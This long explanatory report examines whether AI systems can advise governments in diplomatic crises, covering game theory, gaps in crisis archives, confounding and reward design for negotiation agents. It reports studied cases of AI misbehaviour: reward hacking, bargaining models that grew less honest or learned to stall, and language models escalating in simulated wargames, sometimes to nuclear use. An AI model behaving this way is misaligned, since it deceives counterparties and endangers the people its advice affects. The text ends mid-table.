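A more technical reply is that a program can plan for an opponent who knows how it works. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose at random, with each move equally likely. An opponent who knows this strategy still can't beat it on average. Some self-play methods approach this guarantee in games such as chess.

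An adviser built this way would handle Sudland's false mobilisation better. It would expect a weak Sudland to mobilise when bluffing benefits it, so it would give little weight to a mobilisation that is easy to carry out. But that would put the chance of a strong Sudland back at about 30%, and the adviser would again recommend the lower offer, which risks war. Fearon's models are also equilibrium models and still produce wars, so an adviser can be hard to exploit and still give unsafe advice.

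The guarantee also depends on fixed rules and strictly opposed interests, and a crisis has neither. Pozniak and Sania note that negotiations can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. The two sides also share an interest in preventing an avoidable war, since both would lose from it.

Even with fixed rules, there may be many reasonable outcomes. If both governments know that Sudland is weak, any share for Sudland between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. Schelling argued that logic alone does not determine the division in such a situation, so the result depends on tactics and on what each side expects the other to accept. Norland's program might refuse to give more than 0.55 while Sudland's refuses to take less than 0.65. Either position makes sense if the other side will give way, but if neither does, they fight over a difference of 0.1.

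## Can the historical record show which moves worked?

A ministry might learn from past crises which moves tend to work, even though it can't look up a rival's secrets. To do so, it needs to know what each negotiator did and knew at the time, and how the crisis ended. Each of the main collections of crisis records contains only part of this information.

### What the archives hold

The UCDP collection, from which CSIS took its 333 texts, covers agreements that warring parties signed between 1975 and 2021. In *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts*, Högbladh (2021) counted 355 agreements up to 2018. Of these, 78 settled the whole dispute, 199 settled part of it, and 78 set out how the parties would negotiate.

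Högbladh's *UCDP Peace Agreement Dataset Codebook* lists what researchers record about each agreement, including who signed it, whether it provided for peacekeepers, and whether and when it broke down. The codebook has no entry for offers that a party rejected during the talks. The data can therefore show that an agreement with peacekeepers lasted, but not how anyone persuaded the other side to accept peacekeepers.

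PA-X, a larger database run from the University of Edinburgh, holds 2,257 agreements from more than 170 peace processes between 1990 and 2025, according to PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026). Researchers have coded each agreement for 230 categories of content, but these too describe what the parties signed.

The two databases don't always include the same agreements. In April 1997, Sudan's government signed an agreement with commanders who had broken away from the main rebel movement. PA-X includes it, but UCDP leaves it out because the commanders' factions had not been fighting the government and some had received its support. Högbladh notes that representatives of the oil company Lundin Energy later claimed in a Swedish court case that they had invested in the region because they believed this agreement would secure peace. Software that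 treats every signed text as a settlement between enemies could also infer that the agreement would secure peace.

For crises between states, the best starting point is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project. It defines a crisis as a situation in which a government sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond, and thinks fighting has become more likely. The project's *Version 16* covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, each with a narrative of about 500 words. CPASS's *International Crisis Behavior* describes how that research centre turned the narratives into sequences of events. These sequences are the closest thing to a list of moves, but 500 words is very little for weeks of bargaining, and the scholars who wrote the narratives already knew how each crisis had ended.

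*Foreign Relations of the United States*, one of the sources behind Negot[AI]tor, has far more detail. The series began in 1861, and its volumes reproduce cables, memoranda and minutes from the time. A reader can often see which options American officials considered and why they rejected some of them, but Soviet or Chinese reasoning appears mostly as those officials understood it. A system trained only on this series, or only on National Security Council documents, as the Berkeley adviser was, would learn about each negotiation from the American side.

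Event data are much more plentiful. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) defines them as structured records of "who did what to whom" that software extracts from text. If a newspaper reports that Norland has recalled its ambassador from Sudland, the software adds a row with the date, the two countries and the type of action. One collection, Historical Phoenix, has 8.2 million events from 21.2 million news items between 1945 and 2019, according to *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022).

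These numbers overstate how much usable evidence there is. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) used a newer collection, POLECAT, which then had 2.23 million records for January 2018 to July 2024. The paper discarded about three quarters of them because they named nobody or named one actor and no recipient. ICEWS, an older American system, has 263 records of nuclear detonations between 1995 and 2019, although nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in those years and tests were rare. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) notes that the number of coded events can grow just because there are more news stories, so a system might mistake heavier press coverage for rising tension.

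News reports also miss most of what negotiators say in private, and so do speeches. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (Yoel and Revolinsky, 2026) describes a collection of about 17,700 public remarks by secretaries of state since 1997, but a secretary who rules out a concession at a press conference may be offering it in private.

| Record | Moves | Final terms | Negotiators' reasons |
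|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP and PA-X agreements | No | Yes, usually in full | No |
| ICB narratives | The main ones, in outline | In outline | As scholars reconstruct them |
| *Foreign Relations of the United States* | Many, including secret ones | Sometimes | Yes, mainly for the American side |
| ADST interviews | Some, from memory | Sometimes | Yes, with hindsight |
| Event data | Mostly public ones | Rarely | No |

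### What never reaches the archive

Failed talks leave fewer documents than successful ones. Suppose mediators set a deadline in 100 negotiations, and the parties signed an agreement in 30 and walked out of the other 70. A collection of agreements would contain only the 30, so every deadline in it would seem to have worked.

Researchers have fixed part of this problem. Högbladh explains that early studies often left out agreements that failed to end the violence immediately, which risked biasing their results, and that UCDP began including them in 2006. But this change did not add talks that ended without an agreement. According to CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate*, 40 percent of wars end without any formal agreement. Even when parties sign an agreement, researchers may never obtain a copy, so PeaceRep's *PA-X Data Files* (2026) warns that its collection of 396 local agreements is not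 clearly representative.

Secret offers can distort the record for decades. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. In public, the outcome was credited to the naval blockade and American firmness. Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, played down the trade, and Theodore Sorensen, who had edited it, admitted only in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to a deal. A system trained in 1975 on everything public at the time would have learned that firmness worked, because the concession was missing from its data.

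American law now requires *Foreign Relations of the United States* to be published within 30 years of the events it covers, but volumes on the 1980s are still coming out. The record is therefore thinnest for the most recent crises, which resemble the next one most closely. Other governments may never publish their records.

Each crisis also happens only once. Pozniak and Sania point out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, and that the effects of a diplomatic choice may take months or years to appear. If Norland makes an offer in January and Sudland accepts a ceasefire in March, Sudland may have accepted because of the offer or because its army was running short of fuel.

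Most peace agreements concern civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* covers 2,202 ceasefires, all in civil conflicts. PeaceRep added 63 agreements from 2025 to the PA-X database. Thirty came from Colombia, and at least 13 were between states, eight between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda and five between Thailand and Cambodia.

The terms of civil-war agreements often have no equivalent in a crisis like Slunkin's blockade. In Uppsala's data, 39% of full agreements over who governs a country gave rebels the right to form a political party and 35% brought them into government, but neither term would help Manila and Beijing. The risks differ too, because rebels who sign often have to disarm and then depend on the government to keep its word, while states usually keep their armies. If outside guarantors made rebels more willing to sign, that is weak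 evidence that guarantors would help end a blockade.

### How a helpful concession can look harmful

Even a complete record can mislead a system that simply compares results. Suppose an archive covers 100 crises, 60 hard and 40 easy. Ministers made an early concession in 50 of the hard crises and 10 of the easy ones, because they were more willing to concede when war looked close. "Success" here means the crisis ended without fighting, although a real ministry would need a more careful definition.

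| Successful outcomes | With an early concession | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard crises | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Easy crises | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| All crises | 29 of 60 (48%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

Concessions helped in both easy and hard crises, and doubled the success rate in the hard ones. But across all crises combined, the success rate was 48% after a concession and 65% without one. A system trained only on the combined rates will learn to avoid concessions, even though they helped.

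Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because ministers mostly made concessions in crises that were likely to end badly anyway. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the choice of move and the result. Real peace agreements show signs of a similar pattern. Stronger agreements tend to come from conflicts that are harder to resolve, so simply comparing how long agreements last could make strong provisions look worse than they are.

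If the archive labels each crisis as hard or easy, an analyst can correct the mistake. She calculates the success rate separately for hard and easy crises, then combines the two in the proportions in which they occur:

- With a concession in every crisis: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%
- With no concessions: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%

The concession therefore raises the success rate by 16 percentage points, whereas the raw totals suggested that it lowered the rate by about 17.

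### What a fair comparison needs

Offline evaluation is the general version of this correction. It estimates how well a new policy would have done, using only cases in which people followed their own. A common formula is:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

- n is the number of past cases, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- xᵢ is what the record shows about the situation in case i, aᵢ is the move the negotiator made, and rᵢ is the result, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
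- μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that negotiators in that situation made that move.
- π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would make it.
- V(π) is the average result to expect from the new policy.

The ratio gives extra weight to moves that the new policy favours but past negotiators seldom made. For example, the new policy might be to always concede early. Ministers did this in 50 of the 60 hard crises, so each of those 50 counts 60/50 = 1.2 times. They did it in only 10 of the 40 easy crises, so each of those 10 counts 40/10 = 4 times. Crises without an early concession count zero, because the new policy would always have conceded early. The estimate is (20 × 1.2 + 9 × 4) / 100 = 60%, as before.

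The formula works only if x includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result. In the example, difficulty is the only such factor, and the archive records it. In a real crisis, Norland's minister may have conceded because a spy reported that her army's plans had leaked. If the archive leaves out the report, an analyst will compare her case with crises that look similar but were much less dangerous. Governments try hardest to hide this kind of information, for the reasons Fearon gave, so the most important confounders in crisis bargaining are often missing from the record.

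The formula also requires similar cases in which somebody tried the other move. If ministers had conceded in 59 of the 60 hard crises and held firm in only one, the formula would count that one crisis 60 times when evaluating a policy of never conceding. If it ended well, the estimated success rate for holding firm would be (60 + 32) / 100 = 92%, where 32 is the contribution of the easy crises. If it ended badly, the estimate would be 32%. The advice would therefore depend on the outcome of a single crisis, which could have been luck. If no minister had ever held firm in a hard crisis, the formula could not estimate the policy's success rate at all.

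Such comparisons are rare because each negotiation involves a series of choices. If one side has three options at each of five decisions, it can follow 3⁵ = 243 sequences of moves. Even if governments had spread their choices evenly and a standoff from 1923 were comparable to one from 2021, ICB's 512 crises would include only about two examples of each sequence. In practice, governments avoid some moves almost entirely, and an analyst who wants similar cases will have far fewer than 512.

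A cautious system can stay close to familiar moves, as CHAI did, but a deadlocked negotiation often needs a proposal that nobody has made before.

Historians can also look within a single case for evidence of why the other side acted. If Sudland's cabinet minutes show ministers arguing for acceptance because of a clause on fishing rights, that is good evidence that the clause mattered, even without a second crisis for comparison. Software that searches and translates archives could make this work much faster. But the method depends on having both sides' papers, and minutes can be misleading if officials wrote them with later readers in mind.

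Ministries could make future comparisons easier by writing down, before they act, which options they considered, why they rejected some of them and what they expected to happen. These records would fit well into the "foreign policy data strategy" that the SWP researchers proposed for Germany. Collecting enough cases would take many years, though, and officials may be less candid if they know someone will score their reasoning.

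### What conflict researchers can predict

Researchers have used these collections to learn what usually happens. CSIS finds that only 30 percent of wars between states end in victory for either side, and that 31 percent of high-intensity ones end in a stalemate under a ceasefire. Such figures give reason to question a minister's expectation of a decisive win, or a model built on the assumption that every war ends in a treaty.

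Other studies look for features that go with lasting peace. Among those that Högbladh reviews, a 2008 study by Nilsson found that parties to an agreement tend to keep it even when other rebel groups refuse to sign. In 2017 Matanock found that agreements giving former rebels a place in elections were associated with 80% higher odds that peace would endure. An 80% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. If peace would otherwise have a 50% chance of lasting, the odds are 1 to 1, and raising them to 1.8 to 1 means a chance of about 64%.

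That is still a large difference, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the election clause. Matanock argued that parties choose these clauses to involve foreign governments that can enforce the deal. Parties that choose them may also be more serious about peace from the start. In either case, adding the clause to a draft without that enforcement or commitment might achieve much less.

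These studies mostly explain cases that have already happened. To test whether a pattern can predict new cases, researchers fit a model to earlier cases and check it on later ones, a method called out-of-sample testing. Högbladh's figures allow a very simple version of this test. Between 1991 and 1994, warring parties signed agreements in 28 conflicts, and seven of those conflicts, or one in four, ended as a result. Applied to the 14 conflicts with agreements between 2015 and 2018, that rate predicts three or four endings. One ended, in Colombia, and fighting there resumed in 2018 with groups that had not signed.

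With so few conflicts, a shortfall of this size would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the test doesn't prove that peacemaking had become harder. It does show how uncertain a forecast is when it's based on a few dozen cases from another period. The superpowers stopped supporting many of the warring parties when the Cold War ended, so a model trained on the early 1990s might treat unusual conditions as normal.

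Out-of-sample tests are harder to run on language models, because a model asked to "predict" a ceasefire from 2024 may have read about it during training. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* addresses this by also providing versions of its data with the actors and event types shuffled, so that a model can't simply recall the news. Shuffling is a useful safeguard, but it also removes knowledge that a real forecaster would use, such as the history between Beijing and Manila. The cleanest test is to record forecasts now and compare them with what later happens.

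Some forecasters do publish predictions in advance. VIEWS, a project based in Uppsala and Oslo, issues monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Much of their accuracy comes from persistence, because a country at war this month will usually still be at war next month. New crises are harder to predict, and a high accuracy score can hide this. ICB's total averages about five crises a year worldwide, while the UN's 193 members form 18,528 pairs. Someone who predicted "no crisis" for every pair, every year, would be right well over 99% of the time without ever giving a warning.

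### Why a good forecast can be bad advice

Forecasting and advising require different answers from the same data. In the invented archive, an observer who hears that a minister has made an early concession should lower her estimate of success to 48%, because ministers usually concede when a crisis is hard. That is a correct forecast. But if the minister asks whether to concede, the relevant figure is the 60% that would follow from conceding in every crisis, compared with 44% from never doing so. In the notation that statisticians use for this distinction:

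P(success | concession) = 48%, but P(success | do(concession)) = 60%

The first expression describes crises in which ministers chose to concede for their own reasons. In the second, "do" means that someone sets the move regardless of those reasons. A system can estimate the first very well without learning anything reliable about the second, and more data of the same kind won't help if it leaves out the ministers' reasons.

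Forecasts are most useful for decisions that don't require this second figure. If a model predicts that fighting near a border is likely, an embassy can move families out and a mediator can send staff to the region without knowing which offer would prevent the fighting.

In the German foreign ministry's experiment with UN votes, most of the states that the model picked out as likely to change their vote did so, but this does not show that lobbying changed any votes. Lobbying a state that was going to switch anyway is wasted effort, while a state that the model considered unlikely to switch might have responded to a small concession.

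A ministry could measure how much its lobbying changes votes on resolutions by listing the states worth lobbying, calling a randomly chosen half of them, and comparing how the two halves voted. After several resolutions, it would have a fair estimate of the calls' effect. A government could not responsibly test threats against nuclear-armed rivals this way, because it would have to choose at random which rivals to threaten.

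## Can diplomatic success be written as a reward?

In the invented archive of 100 crises, a crisis counted as a success if it ended without fighting. Anyone who trains a system on diplomatic outcomes must also choose what to reward, and that choice can change the advice. In the naval example, doubling the penalty for war changed the recommendation from a threat to an offer.

### Late results and disputed ones

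An agreement between two governments might collapse in its fourth year. If the reward depends on lasting peace, developers must wait years to calculate it, and the leaders on both sides may have changed by then. Developers can reward a signature immediately, but the system then learns to get signatures, whether or not the agreements last. Pozniak and Sania note that simulation studies rarely measure how long the terms last or how the parties reached them, though a slow build-up of trust can matter as much as the text.

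It is also hard to tell which moves deserve credit. Suppose Norland sends 40 messages over six weeks before settling its bridge dispute with Sudland. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a better result than usual makes all 40 messages more likely, so an insult on day three gets as much credit as the offer on day thirty that settled the dispute. This error shrinks over thousands of simulated talks, because insults also appear in talks that fail, but a few dozen real crises are too few to correct it.

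Governments also want several things at once. Pozniak and Sania list security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home, and conclude that defining success is "partly a political act".

The parties may not even agree whether a past agreement succeeded. The Minsk II agreement of 2015 was supposed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. According to CSIS, from a Ukrainian perspective it only slowed the fighting to the line of contact and set the stage for the 2022 invasion. A developer might have scored Minsk II as a success in 2016, based on the signatures or the drop in fighting, but would have scored it as a failure in 2022 based on whether peace had lasted.

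### Two packages

Suppose the bridge dispute has become a war, and Norland's software compares two packages for ending it. Package A postpones the hardest questions, so there is an 80% chance that both governments will sign it, but if they do, there is only a 30% chance that it will last five years. Package B settles those questions. There is a 50% chance that both governments will sign it, and if they do, a 70% chance that it will last five years.

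A system rewarded for signatures recommends A, by 0.80 to 0.50. A system rewarded for peace after five years recommends B, because 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A designer could combine the two goals by giving signing a weight of w and lasting peace a weight of 1 − w:

- Package A: 0.80w + 0.24(1 − w)
- Package B: 0.50w + 0.35(1 − w)

These are equal when w is about 0.27. A designer would probably have no strong reason to choose 0.3 over 0.2, yet that choice would change the recommendation from B to A.

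If the reward counts years without fighting, which looks more objective, the recommendation depends on how long failed agreements hold. This example counts the years of peace in the next five and assumes that the war continues if the governments don't sign. If a failed agreement holds for one year, A gives 0.8 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.76 years on average and B gives 0.5 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) = 1.90. If it holds for two years, A gives 2.32 and B gives 2.05, so the recommendation switches. The count also treats two quiet years the same whether they save thousands of lives or let one army regroup for a larger attack.

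### How each reward can go wrong

All these numbers are proxies for a goal that nobody can measure directly. A system can often raise a proxy without serving the goal, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

| Reward | What a system could learn to do |
|---|---|
| Agreement signed | Leave disputed clauses vague, or accept terms that are worse than no deal |
| Years without fighting | Recommend surrender, or postpone a war that will be worse later |
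| Gains for one's own side | Bluff, and refuse to compromise until the other side walks out |
| Joint satisfaction | Favour whichever side exaggerates its needs, and ignore people with no seat at the talks |
| Expert ratings | Write drafts that look professional, and repeat mistakes that the experts share |
| Ratings by a language model | Add whatever clauses or phrases the model overrates |

Joint satisfaction may sound the fairest, but there are several ways to turn two governments' gains into one number. In this invented example, the gains are points above each side's walk-away value:

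| Deal | Norland's gain | Sudland's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The system would recommend X if it maximised the sum of the two sides' gains, Y if it maximised their product, and Z if it maximised the smaller gain. John Nash's classic theory of bargaining uses the product, but a government can manipulate this measure. If Sudland convinces the designers that its walk-away value is two points higher than it really is, its apparent gains fall to 0, 2 and 3. The products become 0, 14 and 15, so the system recommends Z instead of Y, and Sudland's actual gain is one point higher.

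Researchers who build games avoid this problem because they set both sides' private values themselves. For their simulated job interview, Hua and colleagues scored each contract against the one that gave the worse-off side the most. A program could find that contract by checking all roughly 10,000 possible contracts. A foreign ministry can't list every possible settlement, and it has to rely on its own intelligence and the other side's claims to judge what the other side would gain.

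### What happened when researchers changed the reward

CHAI learned from Craigslist chats collected for an earlier experiment by He, Chen and colleagues (2018), *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. In their main design, a network chose only the type of move and the price, such as a counter-offer of $150. Separate software then found a suitable sentence in the human chats, which kept the messages readable. When a network chose every word itself, training on a reward made it repetitive, and its three most frequent sentences made up between 82% and 100% of what it wrote.

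The researchers tried three rewards:

- **Own gain** was 1 at the system's target price, 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 at the other side's target.
- **Fairness** rose as the two sides' gains became more equal.
- **Length** was the number of messages in the chat.

A failed negotiation earned −1 in each case. Paid workers then bargained with every version, and with one another for comparison. The gains below appear to cover only completed deals:

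| Negotiator | Average own gain | Talks that ended in a deal | Messages per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Imitation only | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Imitation with hand-written price rules | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Trained on own gain | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| Trained on fairness | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Trained on length | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 |

The version trained on its own gain got its full target price whenever it made a deal, but it made few deals because it had learned to insist on its first offer. Against people, it scored lower on the reward it was trained on than the version that only imitated. With failures counted as −1, as in training, it averaged 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56, while the imitating version averaged about −0.11.

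When the other side was a person on Craigslist, the imitator also did better on the other two rewards, and so on all three. The version trained on fairness made deals that favoured its partner, while the imitator's deals were close to an even split. The version trained on length had shorter chats than the imitator, although training on length did produce longer chats in the books-and-hats game. Despite the Craigslist results, He and colleagues say these systems optimised their rewards while remaining reasonably human-like.

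The researchers blame a problem that Lewis and colleagues also had: the simulated partner used in training gave way more easily than real people.

Training on length also changed how the system bargained. As a buyer, it asked more questions (42% of its messages, compared with 30% for other versions). It also tended to wait for its partner to submit the formal offer, even after they had agreed on a price. A system rewarded for keeping two governments negotiating could learn to stall in the same way.

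In the version with hand-written rules, a learned model chose the type of move, and the rules made the system split the difference and reject any offer below its bottom line. This version got better prices than the imitator, and the workers rated it the most human-like of the systems.

### Adding rewards together

*INA* (Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues, 2023) combined four rewards in a program that sold electronics. The program could change a bundle's contents as well as its price, for example by leaving out a stylus the customer didn't want. The rewards measured whether each message matched the intended move, how much of the opening price the seller kept, whether the program accepted good deals and refused bad ones, and whether it avoided repeating itself.

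Three evaluators rated the results on a scale of 1 to 3, and the full version scored 1.8 for the fairness of its deals. That score fell to 1.4 without the reward for keeping the price high, but only to 1.6 without the reward for accepting only good deals, which the researchers had designed to produce win-win outcomes. If these differences are real, the price reward did more for fairness, even though it sounds more selfish. The evidence is weak, because there were only three evaluators and some of the published averages are below 1, the lowest possible rating.

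The published formula also has a flaw. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the program earns a reward for refusing a price below the seller's minimum, but the formula gives it zero for this whether it refuses or accepts. Suppose a tablet's opening price is $100, the seller's minimum is $80, and a customer offers $60. Accepting still earns 0.6 from the part of the formula that measures the share of the opening price the seller keeps. If a failed sale earns nothing there, the program scores higher by accepting. The researchers' code may differ from the formula, but a ministry would need someone to catch mistakes like this before training began.

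### Newer systems

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. In their simulated sales, each side had a secret limit, and sometimes no price suited both. They defined accepting a price beyond one's own limit as infinitely bad, but the part of the training reward that measured the outcome was zero for such a deal, the same as for walking away.

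The researchers first trained language models to imitate simulated bargaining, then used reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. Before this training, their larger model, acting as a seller, closed 97.3% of the sales that could benefit both sides. After imitation training, it held out for better terms and closed only 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gains fell back to about 40%, almost the same as at the start.

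When no price suited both sides, the smaller model originally still made a deal in 4% of its negotiations as a seller. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, but reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%, and to 6.5% against an opponent it had not faced in training. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so size helped. Bergemann and colleagues still recommend adding an explicit penalty for bad deals and teaching a model to stay within its limits before rewarding it for better terms.

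A reward for signing peace agreements would have the same flaw if it treated a sensible refusal like a disastrous acceptance. Cooperative goals don't remove the problem. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains agents towards a shared objective but gives them zero when talks fail, which can make a poor agreement look better than none.

The dishonesty seen in *Deal or No Deal?* reappeared in *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small language model to bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. The reward was the model's share of the available gain, and no part of it encouraged lying. Trained sellers got higher prices, and a second language model rated them up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

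After one round of training, the model's offers moved past the other side's limit, but it wrote almost the same bland pleasantries as before, so someone reading the messages might not have noticed the change. This version of the model came from training buyer and seller together, which also led to fewer deals and cut the total gain by up to 14% of what was available. Two governments whose advisers each maximised their own side's gain could both end up worse off.

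Some recent results look much more impressive, but they rely on "verifiable" rewards, which a program can calculate from simulated economic outcomes. Nobody can calculate the value of a ceasefire that way. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained agent averaged a reward of 0.580, compared with 0.123 for the best untrained model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model earned more than twice the rewards of much larger ones after it learned to persuade.

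### A language model as the judge

A designer who can't calculate the value of an agreement might ask a judge, either a human expert or a language model, to rate it. Experts are slow and expensive, while a language model can rate thousands of drafts overnight. For its November 2025 article on President Trump's peace plan, CSIS gave the same survey to both kinds of judge, so their answers can be compared.

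The model's assessment matched the experts' on many points. Both were positive about Western investment in rebuilding Ukraine. Both predicted trouble from recognising Russian control of occupied territory, limiting Ukraine's armed forces, and granting a blanket amnesty for war crimes.

The model and the experts disagreed most clearly on sanctions. The model rated easing them or returning frozen Russian assets much lower than the experts did, and its ratings favoured keeping sanctions tight as a means of enforcement. It also treated Ukraine's NATO status as more negotiable than the experts did. It rated demilitarised zones and peacekeepers among the safest security measures, and gave very high ratings to the return of deported Ukrainians, including children. CSIS's article doesn't name the model or give its scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

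The agreement between the language model and the experts is only partly reassuring. The model was probably trained on much of what such experts publish, so the two may make the same mistakes. Both sets of judgments were also guesses about what four parties would accept.

The disagreements would matter much more if the model's ratings became a reward. A negotiator can ignore the model's low ratings of sanctions relief in a survey, but a system trained on those ratings would learn to leave sanctions relief out of all its drafts. Its scores would rise as it did so, even when sanctions relief was the concession most likely to get Russia to sign.

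Optimising for ratings also rewards drafts that the judge overrates by chance. Suppose 1,000 drafts are equally good, each worth 5 points, and the judge's errors are random with a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated draft will typically score about 8.2 but still be worth 5. With ten drafts, the top score would be about 6.5. The more drafts the system tries, the more the winning score exaggerates the draft's quality. Expert ratings have the same weakness, but experts can't rate nearly as many drafts.

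### What could make a reward safer

Designers could keep the goals separate instead of adding them up. Norland's minister would then see that package A has an 80% chance of a signature and a 24% chance of lasting five years, compared with 50% and 35% for package B. If package C offered 45% and 30%, the software could discard it without weighting the goals, because B is better on both. The minister would then choose between A and B. Pozniak and Sania similarly argue that evaluations should reward systems for showing trade-offs and preserving uncertainty.

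This makes the political choice visible, but each figure is an estimate of a proxy, and someone has to decide which goals get a column. With ten columns, few packages would be worse than another on all of them, so the minister could face a long list with little help in choosing.

Another option is a hard limit on escalation. The system would choose the move with the highest expected reward among those with an estimated chance of war below, say, 1%. In the earlier naval example, this would rule out the threat that led to war 5% of the time, however highly the designer valued an agreement. Hard limits work well for prices, since a program can easily reject any offer below a seller's minimum.

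A limit on the risk of war is harder to enforce, because the historical record is a poor basis for estimating that risk. Small risks also add up, so twenty moves with an independent 1% risk each have a combined risk of about 18%. Designers could ban particular moves instead, but a system forbidden to recommend an ultimatum might recommend a "public timetable" that has the same effect. And if Sudland discovered the limit, it could press harder, knowing that Norland's software would never recommend a risky reply.

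Designers could also try to infer a government's goals from its past conduct, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The software looks for a reward that would make the recorded choices sensible, so nobody has to write one. But different goals can explain the same choice. When Norland made Sudland the higher offer of 0.7, its minister may have thought war would be very destructive. She may instead have thought it would do fairly little damage but believed that Sudland was probably strong. These two explanations would lead to different advice in the next crisis.

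More records would help only if they showed what ministers believed at the time. Even then, the method could interpret a minister's blunder as a preference, or attribute to a new government the goals of the one voters had just removed.

The remaining option is to learn from diplomats' preferences. Developers show them pairs of drafts, ask which is better, and fit a reward to their answers. A common formula is:

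P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for drafts A and B. If 75% of diplomats prefer A, r_A is about 1.1 higher than r_B. A reward learned from such comparisons can capture judgements that experienced diplomats find hard to put into words, such as whether a phrase would humiliate the other side.

If the diplomats split evenly, the two drafts get the same reward. That would happen if nobody minded which one the ministry used, but also if half of them thought A betrayed an ally and the other half thought the same of B. A ministry would have to keep the individual answers to distinguish these cases, and settle any dispute itself.

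Raters also judge how a draft reads, long before anyone knows whether it will work. Hua and colleagues attribute the habits that make assistants poor negotiators to training on people's preferences. When their small model played the buyer, only 3% of its opening bids were below its target price before SocialRL training, compared with 78% afterwards. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* similarly finds that training on preferences doesn't reliably make models respect hard economic limits. Diplomats would probably judge a negotiation better than ordinary raters, but they might still prefer a graceful draft to an awkward one that would keep the peace for longer.

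## How language models behave in simulated crises

Most ministries that want advice from AI will probably use a general-purpose language model, as Balakrishnan and CSIS do, rather than train a system on diplomatic outcomes. Nobody has rewarded such a model for diplomacy, but its training may still have made it more or less likely to recommend force. Researchers test this by putting models in an invented crisis and recording the models' choices. They look mainly for escalation, meaning a move to a more coercive or violent level of conflict.

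### Early wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that simulated eight invented countries, each named after a colour. Each country had goals and a history that loosely resembled those of a real state. In each simulation, the same language model made the decisions for all eight countries over 14 turns, each representing a day.

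On every turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from a trade agreement to a nuclear strike. A separate language model then summarised the consequences. Some simulations started in peace, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

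All five models escalated to some extent, and most did so even when the simulation began in peace. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models' written reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. No people played, so the experiment can't show whether human leaders would have done better.

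*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that the models in that study could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the same result more strongly, calling the models "significantly more aggressive" and unable to take proper account of differences between opponents.

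### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play against each other. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

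On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and separately chose one. The two did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only descriptions of the options, while Payne gave each one a value for scoring:

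| Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender; a symbolic gesture of restraint |
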